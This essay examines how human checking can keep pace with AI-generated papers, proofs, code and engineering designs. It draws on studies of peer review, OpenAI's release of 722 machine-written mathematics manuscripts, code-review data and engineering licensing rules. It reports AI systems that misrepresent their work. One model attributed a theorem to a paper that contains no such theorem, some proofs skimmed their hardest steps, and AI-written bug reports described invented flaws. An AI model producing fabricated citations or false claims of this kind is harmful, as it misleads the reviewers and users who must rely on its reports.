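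The loop's strength in practice depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the load rises, and the best evidence is fairly reassuring. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes the same loop but also cites the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees were about as consistent after submissions grew fivefold as they had been before. However, both experiments predate ChatGPT, and the number of reviewers had grown as fast as submissions.

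### Is collapse inevitable?

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) calls the collapse of honest research effort a "mathematical inevitability" as long as human reviewing capacity stays fixed while the volume of claims and the ease of faking quality grow exponentially.

Their model starts from "verification pressure", the time needed to check all incoming claims divided by the time available. If a conference receives 3,000 claims that take 10 hours each to check, and has 15,000 hours of reviewing time, the pressure is 2, and reviewers can properly check half the claims. They judge the rest by signals they can assess quickly, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose.

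Authors respond by dividing their effort between research that would survive a check and polish that impresses reviewers who don't check. They stop making any honest effort once (1 − *q*)*γ* ≥ *f*′(0), where *q* is the share of claims reviewers check, *γ* is the payoff from polish when nobody checks, and *f*′(0) is the payoff from the first bit of honest effort.

Suppose the first bit of honest effort yields 1 and polish yields 1.5. Honest effort disappears when reviewers check a third of claims or fewer, which means a pressure of 3 or more. But if polish yields only 0.8, honest effort never disappears, even if reviewers check nothing. In this model, a flood of submissions with fixed review capacity therefore causes collapse only if polish also yields more than honest effort.

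Heavily AI-written papers have done poorly at *Organization Science*. Whatever the cause, this hardly suggests that polish now helps papers more there, whereas You et al. assume that AI will keep increasing the benefit of polish.

You and colleagues also warn that a venue can look healthy after its authors have stopped trying. Their formula for the correlation between scores and true quality supports this. If the errors in the low-effort signals vary as much as true quality does, the correlation is 0.89 at a pressure of 2 and never falls below 0.71, however high the pressure gets. The 0.89 seems too high, because the formula assumes every paper gets a blend of careful and careless review, while they describe each paper as getting one or the other. On that description, the figure would be 0.82, but the condition for collapse would be the same.

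The assumption of fixed capacity matters more. Naito shows that if the reviewing load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant number of hours, the load eventually overtakes capacity. If capacity also grows by a constant percentage, the load overtakes it only if the load grows faster. At NeurIPS, capacity clearly wasn't fixed, even allowing for new reviewers' inexperience. Between 2014 and 2025, submissions grew by about 26% a year and the number of reviewers by about 27%.

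Reviewers' workload depends heavily on where the extra papers come from. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated a research community with AI agents and found that population growth barely changed the workload, because new researchers review as well as write. After ten years, the average active reviewer wrote 2.07 reviews with growth and 2.25 without it. Resubmitting rejected papers adds work without adding reviewers, and combined with population growth it produced more submissions than the two effects would have separately.

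You et al. don't think peer review is doomed either. They use the prediction to argue for expanding review capacity with AI that runs code and tests claims, and against the view that reviewers should avoid AI altogether. Their argument shows that something has to change if claims keep multiplying, but recruiting more reviewers or admitting fewer papers would also reduce the pressure.

Overload is a greater concern for journals than for NeurIPS, because journal submissions seem to have grown much faster than the supply of reviewers. By Naito's formula, if the load grows by 20% a year, doubling reviewer capacity once would delay overload by less than four years. At that rate, Elsevier's submissions would also grow from 4.2 million in 2025 to about 26 million in 2035. Human authors using chatbots would struggle to write that many papers, but AI systems that produce whole papers on their own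 might be able to.

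## What happens when hundreds of machine-written proofs arrive at once?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 "result families", or groups of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. OpenAI had started training the model less than six weeks earlier, on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

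OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

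### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and replacing an outdated citation.

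Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* also credits the company. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both could be true if an outsider reported the error and OpenAI then audited the related papers, but this is unsettled. If OpenAI's audit caught the error within a day, the company could presumably have run it before publishing, and if outsiders caught the error, they were doing the company's checking.

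The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This figure is a poor estimate of the error rate because most of the papers had been public for barely a day. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals, and it is unclear how many of the results have been confirmed by outside mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

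Errors are particularly damaging in mathematics because papers build on one another. If a result depends on ten papers, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious error, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are free of serious errors.

### What a proof assistant checks

OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean as well as in prose. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program then checks that every step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps. If a sign error breaks the argument, the check fails. The proof's length and the author's reputation hardly matter, so a formal proof is nearly as easy to check as a completed Sudoku.

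About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the repository. If that share also holds for the 372 families, roughly 215 of them have only a prose proof. Formalising those may not take very long. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find its September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Formalisation may take longer in some fields, because someone has to define the objects in Lean before anyone can prove things about them, and Lean's libraries cover some fields much better than others.

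Even when a proof passes Lean's check, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose the claim is that every "tame" surface has some useful property, but the Lean definition of "tame" accidentally includes two conditions that no surface can meet together. The theorem then passes easily, because any claim about every member of an empty collection is true, but it proves nothing about the surfaces in the paper. Engineers who formally verify chips face the same difficulty with their specifications.

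One way to reduce this work is to put the theorem in a short separate file and have a tool confirm that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. An expert can then read the statement and its definitions and skip the proof. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians formed in September, recommends such a file in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It also asks companies to state how complete each formalisation is, since some formal proofs assume standard results from the literature.

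Lean doesn't check whether a proof gives credit to earlier work. In August, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages on ten open problems, along with Lean proofs. Experts who read it said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, as Scientific American reported.

Verification in Lean also doesn't show whether a result is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts related to number theory, his specialty. He considered only seven relevant and found just one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

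Finally, a correct proof may not teach anyone anything. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but couldn't understand the paper and said he would have rejected it as a journal editor. With a Lean proof, he could be sure the theorem is true but still not know why, and knowing why often helps mathematicians solve the next problem.

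### How long do experts take to check a proof?

The First Proof project shows how much work remains when nobody has formalised a proof. In its first round, in February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own research, whose solutions they had kept private, and gave anyone a week to work on them with AI. OpenAI tried all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The organisers did not grade the answers and found some nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. They also couldn't always tell how much a human had helped.

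*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. They gave ten new unpublished problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours to answer without human help. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the answers. Two or three of them read each answer without knowing which system had produced it. They could pass an answer as essentially flawless or as needing minor revisions, meaning corrections so routine that nobody would need to check them. Otherwise they asked for major revisions or rejected it.

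| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 answers passed. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical failure, and faults also disrupted Momus's run.

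Judging by the editors' summaries, at least five of the rejected answers included a statement that they were incomplete. Half of the other 34 answers passed, so the proofs these systems presented as finished were right about half the time. The error rate could be far lower for the published results from OpenAI's October model, because the model is newer and probably much stronger, and the company chose which results to publish.

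ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced each answer for about $12. If the referees worked for the full two days, checking each answer took about a day and a half of expert time. New mathematics may take longer to check, because these problems already had human solutions to compare with and answers were limited to 12 pages.

At the same rate, checking all 722 OpenAI manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, or roughly five years of work for one person. That isn't much for the world's mathematicians as a whole, but only a few specialists can judge any given paper.

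Abouzaid and colleagues also say the AI systems tended to work through routine steps meticulously and skim over the hardest ones. For a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to a real paper that contains no such theorem. In another proof, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole argument depended on that technical distinction. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to spot this error.

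The quality of the writing did not reliably show which proofs were correct. Referees found one of ChatGPT's rejected answers generally lucid, although it lacked the most crucial step. A UCLA answer was correct, even though they considered it too badly written to publish. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in Futurism that AI can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs.

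### Should OpenAI have checked first?

Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, welcomed the October release as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Supporters can reasonably argue that mathematicians have gained a great deal if even half of the claims are correct, and that holding the claims back until someone had checked them would have kept useful ideas from people who could build on them. Mathematicians also post their own preprints before peer review.

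But the author of a preprint normally understands the argument, has checked it and takes responsibility for it. Perhaps nobody has done this for some of these manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

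Most mathematicians don't have to read the papers, but a doctoral student whose thesis problem appears on the list can't ignore the claimed solution. The student or a supervisor has to check it, because the student needs a new problem if it is right, but switching would waste years of work if it is wrong. Even finding out what is on the list takes time, since the abstracts alone fill about 40 pages.

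AI could also make mathematicians more secretive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, which would make it harder to find people who know enough to review the results.

AGMAI published its recommendations a week before the release, after more than 600 mathematicians answered its survey. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about an advisory board, but they set up an independent panel instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say, apart from confidentiality requirements. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice, but the company followed only part of it.

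| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Cite related earlier work and write each proof as a readable paper | Results were uneven: one mathematician praised the citations in papers he looked at, while others found some papers unreadable |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Posted the papers in its own GitHub repository |
| Name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost | Published some reasoning summaries and computing estimates, but no prompts or model name |
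| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state the status of the rest | Formalised about 42% of the main results and warned that others might contain errors |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how they were chosen | Reported how many problems it had attempted |
| Fund work to understand the results, with independent nonprofits allocating the money | Promised workshops and conferences, without giving dates |

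Knowing how many problems a model failed to solve helps readers judge its apparent successes. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the other 3,700. That adds 185 false solutions, so 38% of its apparent successes are wrong. If it had attempted 600 problems and solved the same 300, the same 5% rate would add 15 false solutions, or about 5% of its apparent successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would let outsiders see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

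AGMAI's most useful recommendation is probably that companies support the work of understanding what they release. A company that has to pay for this work has a reason to publish fewer, clearer papers. AGMAI would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether, but it has no power over them.

Mathematicians can also change what they reward. After 32 of them met at Harvard in late October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended that departments give credit in hiring and promotion for turning a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. A young mathematician who spends six months doing this may have little to show a hiring committee, because the profession mainly rewards people for being the first to prove a theorem. Participants also insisted that authors remain responsible for their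 claims even after a formal or AI-based check.

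## What happens to code review when AI writes most of the code?

Software teams keep better records of review than mathematicians do, because their systems log every proposed change and every comment reviewers write on it. A pull request shows which lines an author wants to add, alter or delete, usually with a note explaining why. Reviewers comment on specific lines, and the author revises the change before merging it into the shared code.

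Automated tests catch some mistakes before a person looks, and the reviewer should catch what the tests miss. For example, a change that lets customers pay in euros might pass every test and still duplicate a currency converter that a colleague wrote last year. Reviewing also spreads knowledge of the code, so more than one person can repair it later.

### One company doubles its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company set no limits on spending on AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracked 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

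It took ten months to roughly reach the target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output with that person's own earlier output, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the researchers would attribute a rise of about 36% to AI, rather than the full 50%. By this estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the old level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and stricter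 methods gave smaller estimates, one statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The company also had more active developers by then, so the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each one doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written | near zero | about 90% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
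| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's comment | about 39% | about 21% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in volume. The company now handles about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to handle. On that scale, the number that drew comments from human reviewers rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that drew none rose from 61 to about 245. The number with no human review at all rose from 11 to about 99.

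The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approved silently may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Still, commented reviews didn't increase with the load, so it looks as if reviewers had reached the limit of their attention.

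Waiting times rose too, as queueing theory would predict. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that got a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests came down again, but only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

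### Why stable revert rates say little about quality

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. A manager could easily take this as proof that the lost scrutiny had made little difference.

The merge rate is nearly useless here. It counts how often changes get through the gate, and a more lenient gate keeps it high.

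Reverts are better evidence, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to one change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Clumsy code that slows every later change will rarely be reverted. The number of bad changes, which is what affects customers, can also grow while the share reverted stays the same. If 2% of changes are bad enough to undo, that is 2 of the original 100 and about 6 of the 310.

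He and colleagues looked for other signs of damage. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. This comparison misses any bug that a colleague fixed. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop and that they can't rule out slower damage, which seems right.

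Some evidence from open-source projects is reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and every change had already passed whatever checks the project had. We therefore can't infer from this result what would happen if projects checked changes less thoroughly.

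It isn't clear that code review is becoming less thorough everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that on public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. The answer depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

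### What the reviewers say

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They did the research at Microsoft and describe the company they studied only as the large multinational they work for.

Of the 322 people who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees saw this as a good change because AI now handled the small errors and left them free to think about the design. Others had made the shift because they no longer had time to review the code line by line.

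Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes had also become more common. One interviewee used to check code only lightly if it came from colleagues who normally wrote sound code, but now felt that every change needed the scrutiny an intern's would get. Journal editors face the same problem when they can no longer take polished prose as a sign of careful work.

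AI improved some things. Descriptions that lacked needed context had become rarer, and so had the same mistakes turning up again and again.

AI review did not seem to solve the problem of volume. Most respondents who used it thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but people who used it, or saw more of it, had no less difficulty keeping up. Those who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to it. Even if each review is faster, the total work can grow. For example, if AI cuts the time per review by a fifth but the number of pull requests doubles, total reviewing time rises by 60%.

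Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to the review process, apart from AI review itself, had helped most. Each respondent could pick two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Picked it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
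| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors wait until a change is ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |

Three of these six strategies require more work from the author, the person AI has saved the most time. Adding reviewers ranked much lower. But the ranking partly reflects how many people had experienced each strategy. Only 12% had experienced review training or knowledge-sharing sessions, and 10% picked them.

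All of this is self-reported. Developers can tell whether they feel overwhelmed, but they have little way of knowing how many bugs they miss, and a strategy they find helpful may not help them catch more. Only 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and those with strong feelings about code review were probably more likely to respond.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

The best test so far comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs.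 An agent running on a model released five months earlier found 47.7%.

The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only after merging. If human reviewers caught 50 of 100 such bugs, the agent would find about 40 of those and 32 of the 50 they missed, for a total of 72. Together, the reviewers and the agent would find 82. By the same arithmetic, the agent would find more bugs than any team that catches fewer than about 76% of its bugs.

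I would not lean on that number too heavily, because

 the models may have seen these public projects, and the later fixes, during training. On 800 tasks from a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Agents also did worse on large changes. And the test doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent could score with one good comment and four worthless ones.

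False alarms take up the time that AI review is meant to save. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) looked at 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. In about 60% of them, no more than 30% of the comments raised a significant issue, by a measure based largely on keywords. They also found that developers merged 45.2% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. That gap is weak evidence against the tools, because a pull request with no human reviewer may be one that nobody wanted. The tools were also older than the ones Yang and colleagues tested.

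### curl stops paying for bug reports

Unlike a company, which can tell its employees to check their work before submitting it, an open-source project takes submissions from strangers. One such project is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced a bug bounty that offered up to $2,000 for each report of a security flaw (Stenberg, 2019, *the curl hackerone bug bounty*).

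The curl project's bug bounty worked well for years, leading to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paying out more than $100,000, according to Stenberg (2026) in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. More than 15% of reports used to describe real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as the project received a flood of what he calls AI slop. His team had to read more than twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven, and some took a long time to disprove. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping that without the money people would stop sending invented flaws.

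AI may not explain the whole decline. Stenberg suggests that researchers may have found the easy bugs in the first five years, which would also lower the share of real reports. He suspects that the bounties attracted bad reports, but other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby and Node, saw no comparable surge. He says he doesn't know why curl fared worse.

Over the same period, curl had no such trouble with pull requests. About 200 automated jobs test each one, and nobody on the team has to look at it until it passes. But a security report is a claim in prose, so a person has to work out whether the flaw exists, much as a person has to check a written proof while a computer can check one in Lean.

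### Should a person read every change?

Some companies have stopped reading their code. At StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, people write specifications and scenarios, and AI agents write and test code until it satisfies both. The company's rules forbid humans to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, after factories where robots can work with the lights off. By contrast, Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request.

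In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing code written by agents, because agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply and mandatory human review neither gives real assurance nor keeps up with the volume. The company that He and colleagues studied illustrates the second point. If it had required human approval for all 310 changes, its reviewers would probably have produced more silent approvals, which protect nobody. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had slipped past whatever review the projects had.

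But Monperrus's claim about every purpose goes too far, because one purpose of review is for people to understand the code they are responsible for, and an agent can't understand it for them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said that reviewing already felt less like a chance to mentor authors.

The usual argument for keeping people involved is about responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If unread code leaks customers' data, the company can still be liable even though nobody there judged the code acceptable.

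The better argument for human review may be technical. Even a person who reads the code badly may still notice something that every AI reviewer would miss. AI reviewers are a strong safeguard only if they miss different bugs from each other and from the AI that wrote the code. If their misses were independent, a second agent as good as the best one would find 72% of the bugs that the first one missed, and the pair would find about 92% of all the bugs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several agents improved performance by only 4.7%, at more than five times the cost. The limit of five comments may have held the agents back, but they seem to miss mostly the same bugs.

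StrongDM's engineers still have to check for what their scenarios leave out, just as someone has to read the definitions in a Lean proof. If no scenario covers refunds, the agents can write code that passes every scenario but refunds customers twice.

Most companies will probably settle between these two rules, with people reading the code that handles passwords and leaving typo fixes to machines. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

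## Who vouches for machine-made designs of buildings, chips and materials?

A structural engineer in the United States has less freedom to skip review than a software company, which can decide for itself that nobody needs to read a change. State rules set out what the engineer must have done before sealing a drawing.

The Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions* uses the term "responsible charge" for the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions. The engineer must personally make any decision that could endanger the public, or approve it before anyone acts on it. The engineer must also judge other people's recommendations before using them, and know how capable the people doing the work are.

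Under the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), these decisions include choosing which alternatives to investigate and comparing them. An engineer who signs must be able to answer detailed questions from another licensed engineer in the same field. Someone who can't explain why a building has concrete walls rather than steel bracing would probably fail that test, even if the walls are sound.

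Florida defines certification as a statement that the engineer did the work by accepted procedures, to the best of the engineer's knowledge. The definition expressly excludes any guarantee, so a seal is not a guarantee that the building will stand.

### Is it enough to check a finished design?

States and professional societies don't quite agree on how involved an engineer must be in the work. New Mexico's statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, requires enough direction and control to ensure that a licensed engineer has critically examined the work. The engineers' society NSPE has a stricter definition, which its ethics board quotes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. It requires involvement from conception to completion, and an engineer who only reviews finished drawings doesn't meet it.

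Read literally, that would stop an engineer from sealing anything a machine had designed in one go, however careful the check. The ethics board was less strict in the case it was judging. An environmental engineer had used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report and plans for groundwater works. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory look, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted the use of a drafting tool but ruled that sealing the tool's output without responsible charge was unethical. It compared the tool to an intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints and challenges the answers.

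The engineer in this case had recently lost a senior colleague who used to review the drafts. Nobody filled that role, so the client ended up checking them.

Other engineering bodies also leave responsibility with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers does so in *Policy Statement 573* (2024), on the grounds that AI cannot be held accountable. For Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) say in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* that engineers cannot delegate sign-off to a tool, and recommend independent review wherever AI influences safety-critical parts of a design. The principle predates today's AI, as the Florida Administrative Code rule *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* has made engineers responsible since 1993 for the results of any software they use.

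The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) tells licensees in its AI guidelines that they must be able to reproduce an AI tool's output without any AI program. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted as a guideline, tells engineers not to rely on AI output where safety is at stake unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it.

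It's unclear how an engineer could obey either of these to the letter, because nobody can follow a large neural network's calculations step by step or repeat a search through thousands of designs by hand. The sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to justify the chosen design by ordinary methods, however the software found it, which is demanding but possible.

ASCE (2025) warns that overreliance on AI may also tempt engineers to work beyond their competence. A bridge engineer who could never have drawn a hospital's ventilation system can now get plausible drawings of one in an afternoon, but is no better at checking them.

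### 500 frames for one building

Suppose a tool offers an engineer 500 steel frames for an office building, and every one of them satisfies the building code's load rules.

Once someone has fixed the loads, dimensions and materials, code-checking software can determine whether each beam is strong enough, whether the floors sag too much and whether the building sways too far in the wind. It can do this for all 500 frames, and the engineer gains little by repeating the calculations. It makes more sense to test the software on a few problems with known answers, as the British Columbia guidance suggests.

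But the loads come from an assumption about how people will use the building. Suppose a beam 9 metres long supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 4 kilonewtons per square metre, and the tool allows another 2.4 for people and furniture, a standard figure for American offices. US engineers multiply the floor's weight by a safety factor of 1.2 and the allowance by 1.6, for a total of 8.64 kilonewtons per square metre. The load on each metre of beam is then *w* = 25.9 kilonewtons, and the largest bending moment, *wL*²/8, is about 262 kilonewton-metres.

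If the tenant plans to keep paper archives on that floor, the load allowance should be about 6 kilonewtons per square metre rather than 2.4. This raises the bending moment by two-thirds, to 437 kilonewton-metres. A tool that minimises steel might have trimmed the beam until it used 98% of its strength under the office load, in which case none of the 500 frames would be strong enough to meet the code. Comparing the frames with each other wouldn't reveal this because they all share the same mistake, so somebody has to ask the client about the archives.

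The engineer also has to judge whether a crew can build the frame. The original design for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City hung two walkways from the ceiling on the same long rods. These rods were awkward to make and install, so the steel fabricator replaced each one with two shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the change without calculating its effect, and in 1981 the walkways fell and killed 114 people. Late changes like this are likely when a tool produces 500 frames without accounting for how steelworkers will reach the bolts.

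Two structures can pass the same strength check but fail differently if something goes wrong. One frame might spread the load over 20 columns, so that if a lorry destroys one, its neighbours can carry the floor. Another might use less steel by hanging everything from two large trusses, but losing one truss could bring down the building. Software can simulate the loss of a column or a truss. Some codes require this for certain buildings, but for the rest it happens only if the engineer thinks to ask for it.

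A long search also makes small gaps in the check more dangerous. Suppose the tool tries 100,000 frames, only 400 are sound, and the code-checker wrongly passes one unsound frame in a thousand. About 100 unsound frames pass along with the 400 sound ones, so a fifth of the approved frames are unsound even though the false acceptance rate is only 0.1%. If the tool ranks the frames by how little steel they use, the unsound ones will probably cluster near the top, because too little steel is often what makes a frame unsound.

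So the engineer should discard the frames that depend on a single member or need dozens of different beam sizes, choose two or three that differ in kind, and analyse those properly with a second program, rather than just sealing the cheapest. That might take a week or two. Reading all 500 at two hours each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

### Are engineers overloaded?

There is little evidence on whether AI produces engineering designs faster than licensed engineers can check them. Journals count their submissions and software companies log their pull requests, but no engineering board appears to publish how many AI-made designs its licensees seal or how long they spend on each. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors to its licensees, reports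 a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, but gives no figures. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) describes fraudulent seals and documents as a growing issue, but forgery doesn't show that licensed engineers are short of time.

The increase in review work will also probably be smaller here than at journals. An author who writes five papers can submit all five, but a developer with 500 frame designs puts up one building, and only the final design needs a seal. The number of buildings depends on land, money and construction crews, and AI has done little to make those cheaper.

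Engineers inside firms could still be overloaded. An engineer who seals 20 projects a year and spends 40 hours checking each one needs 800 hours. If AI lets the drafting team finish 40 projects, checking them as carefully would take 1,600 hours, most of a working year. A firm under pressure might not allow that much time. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening.

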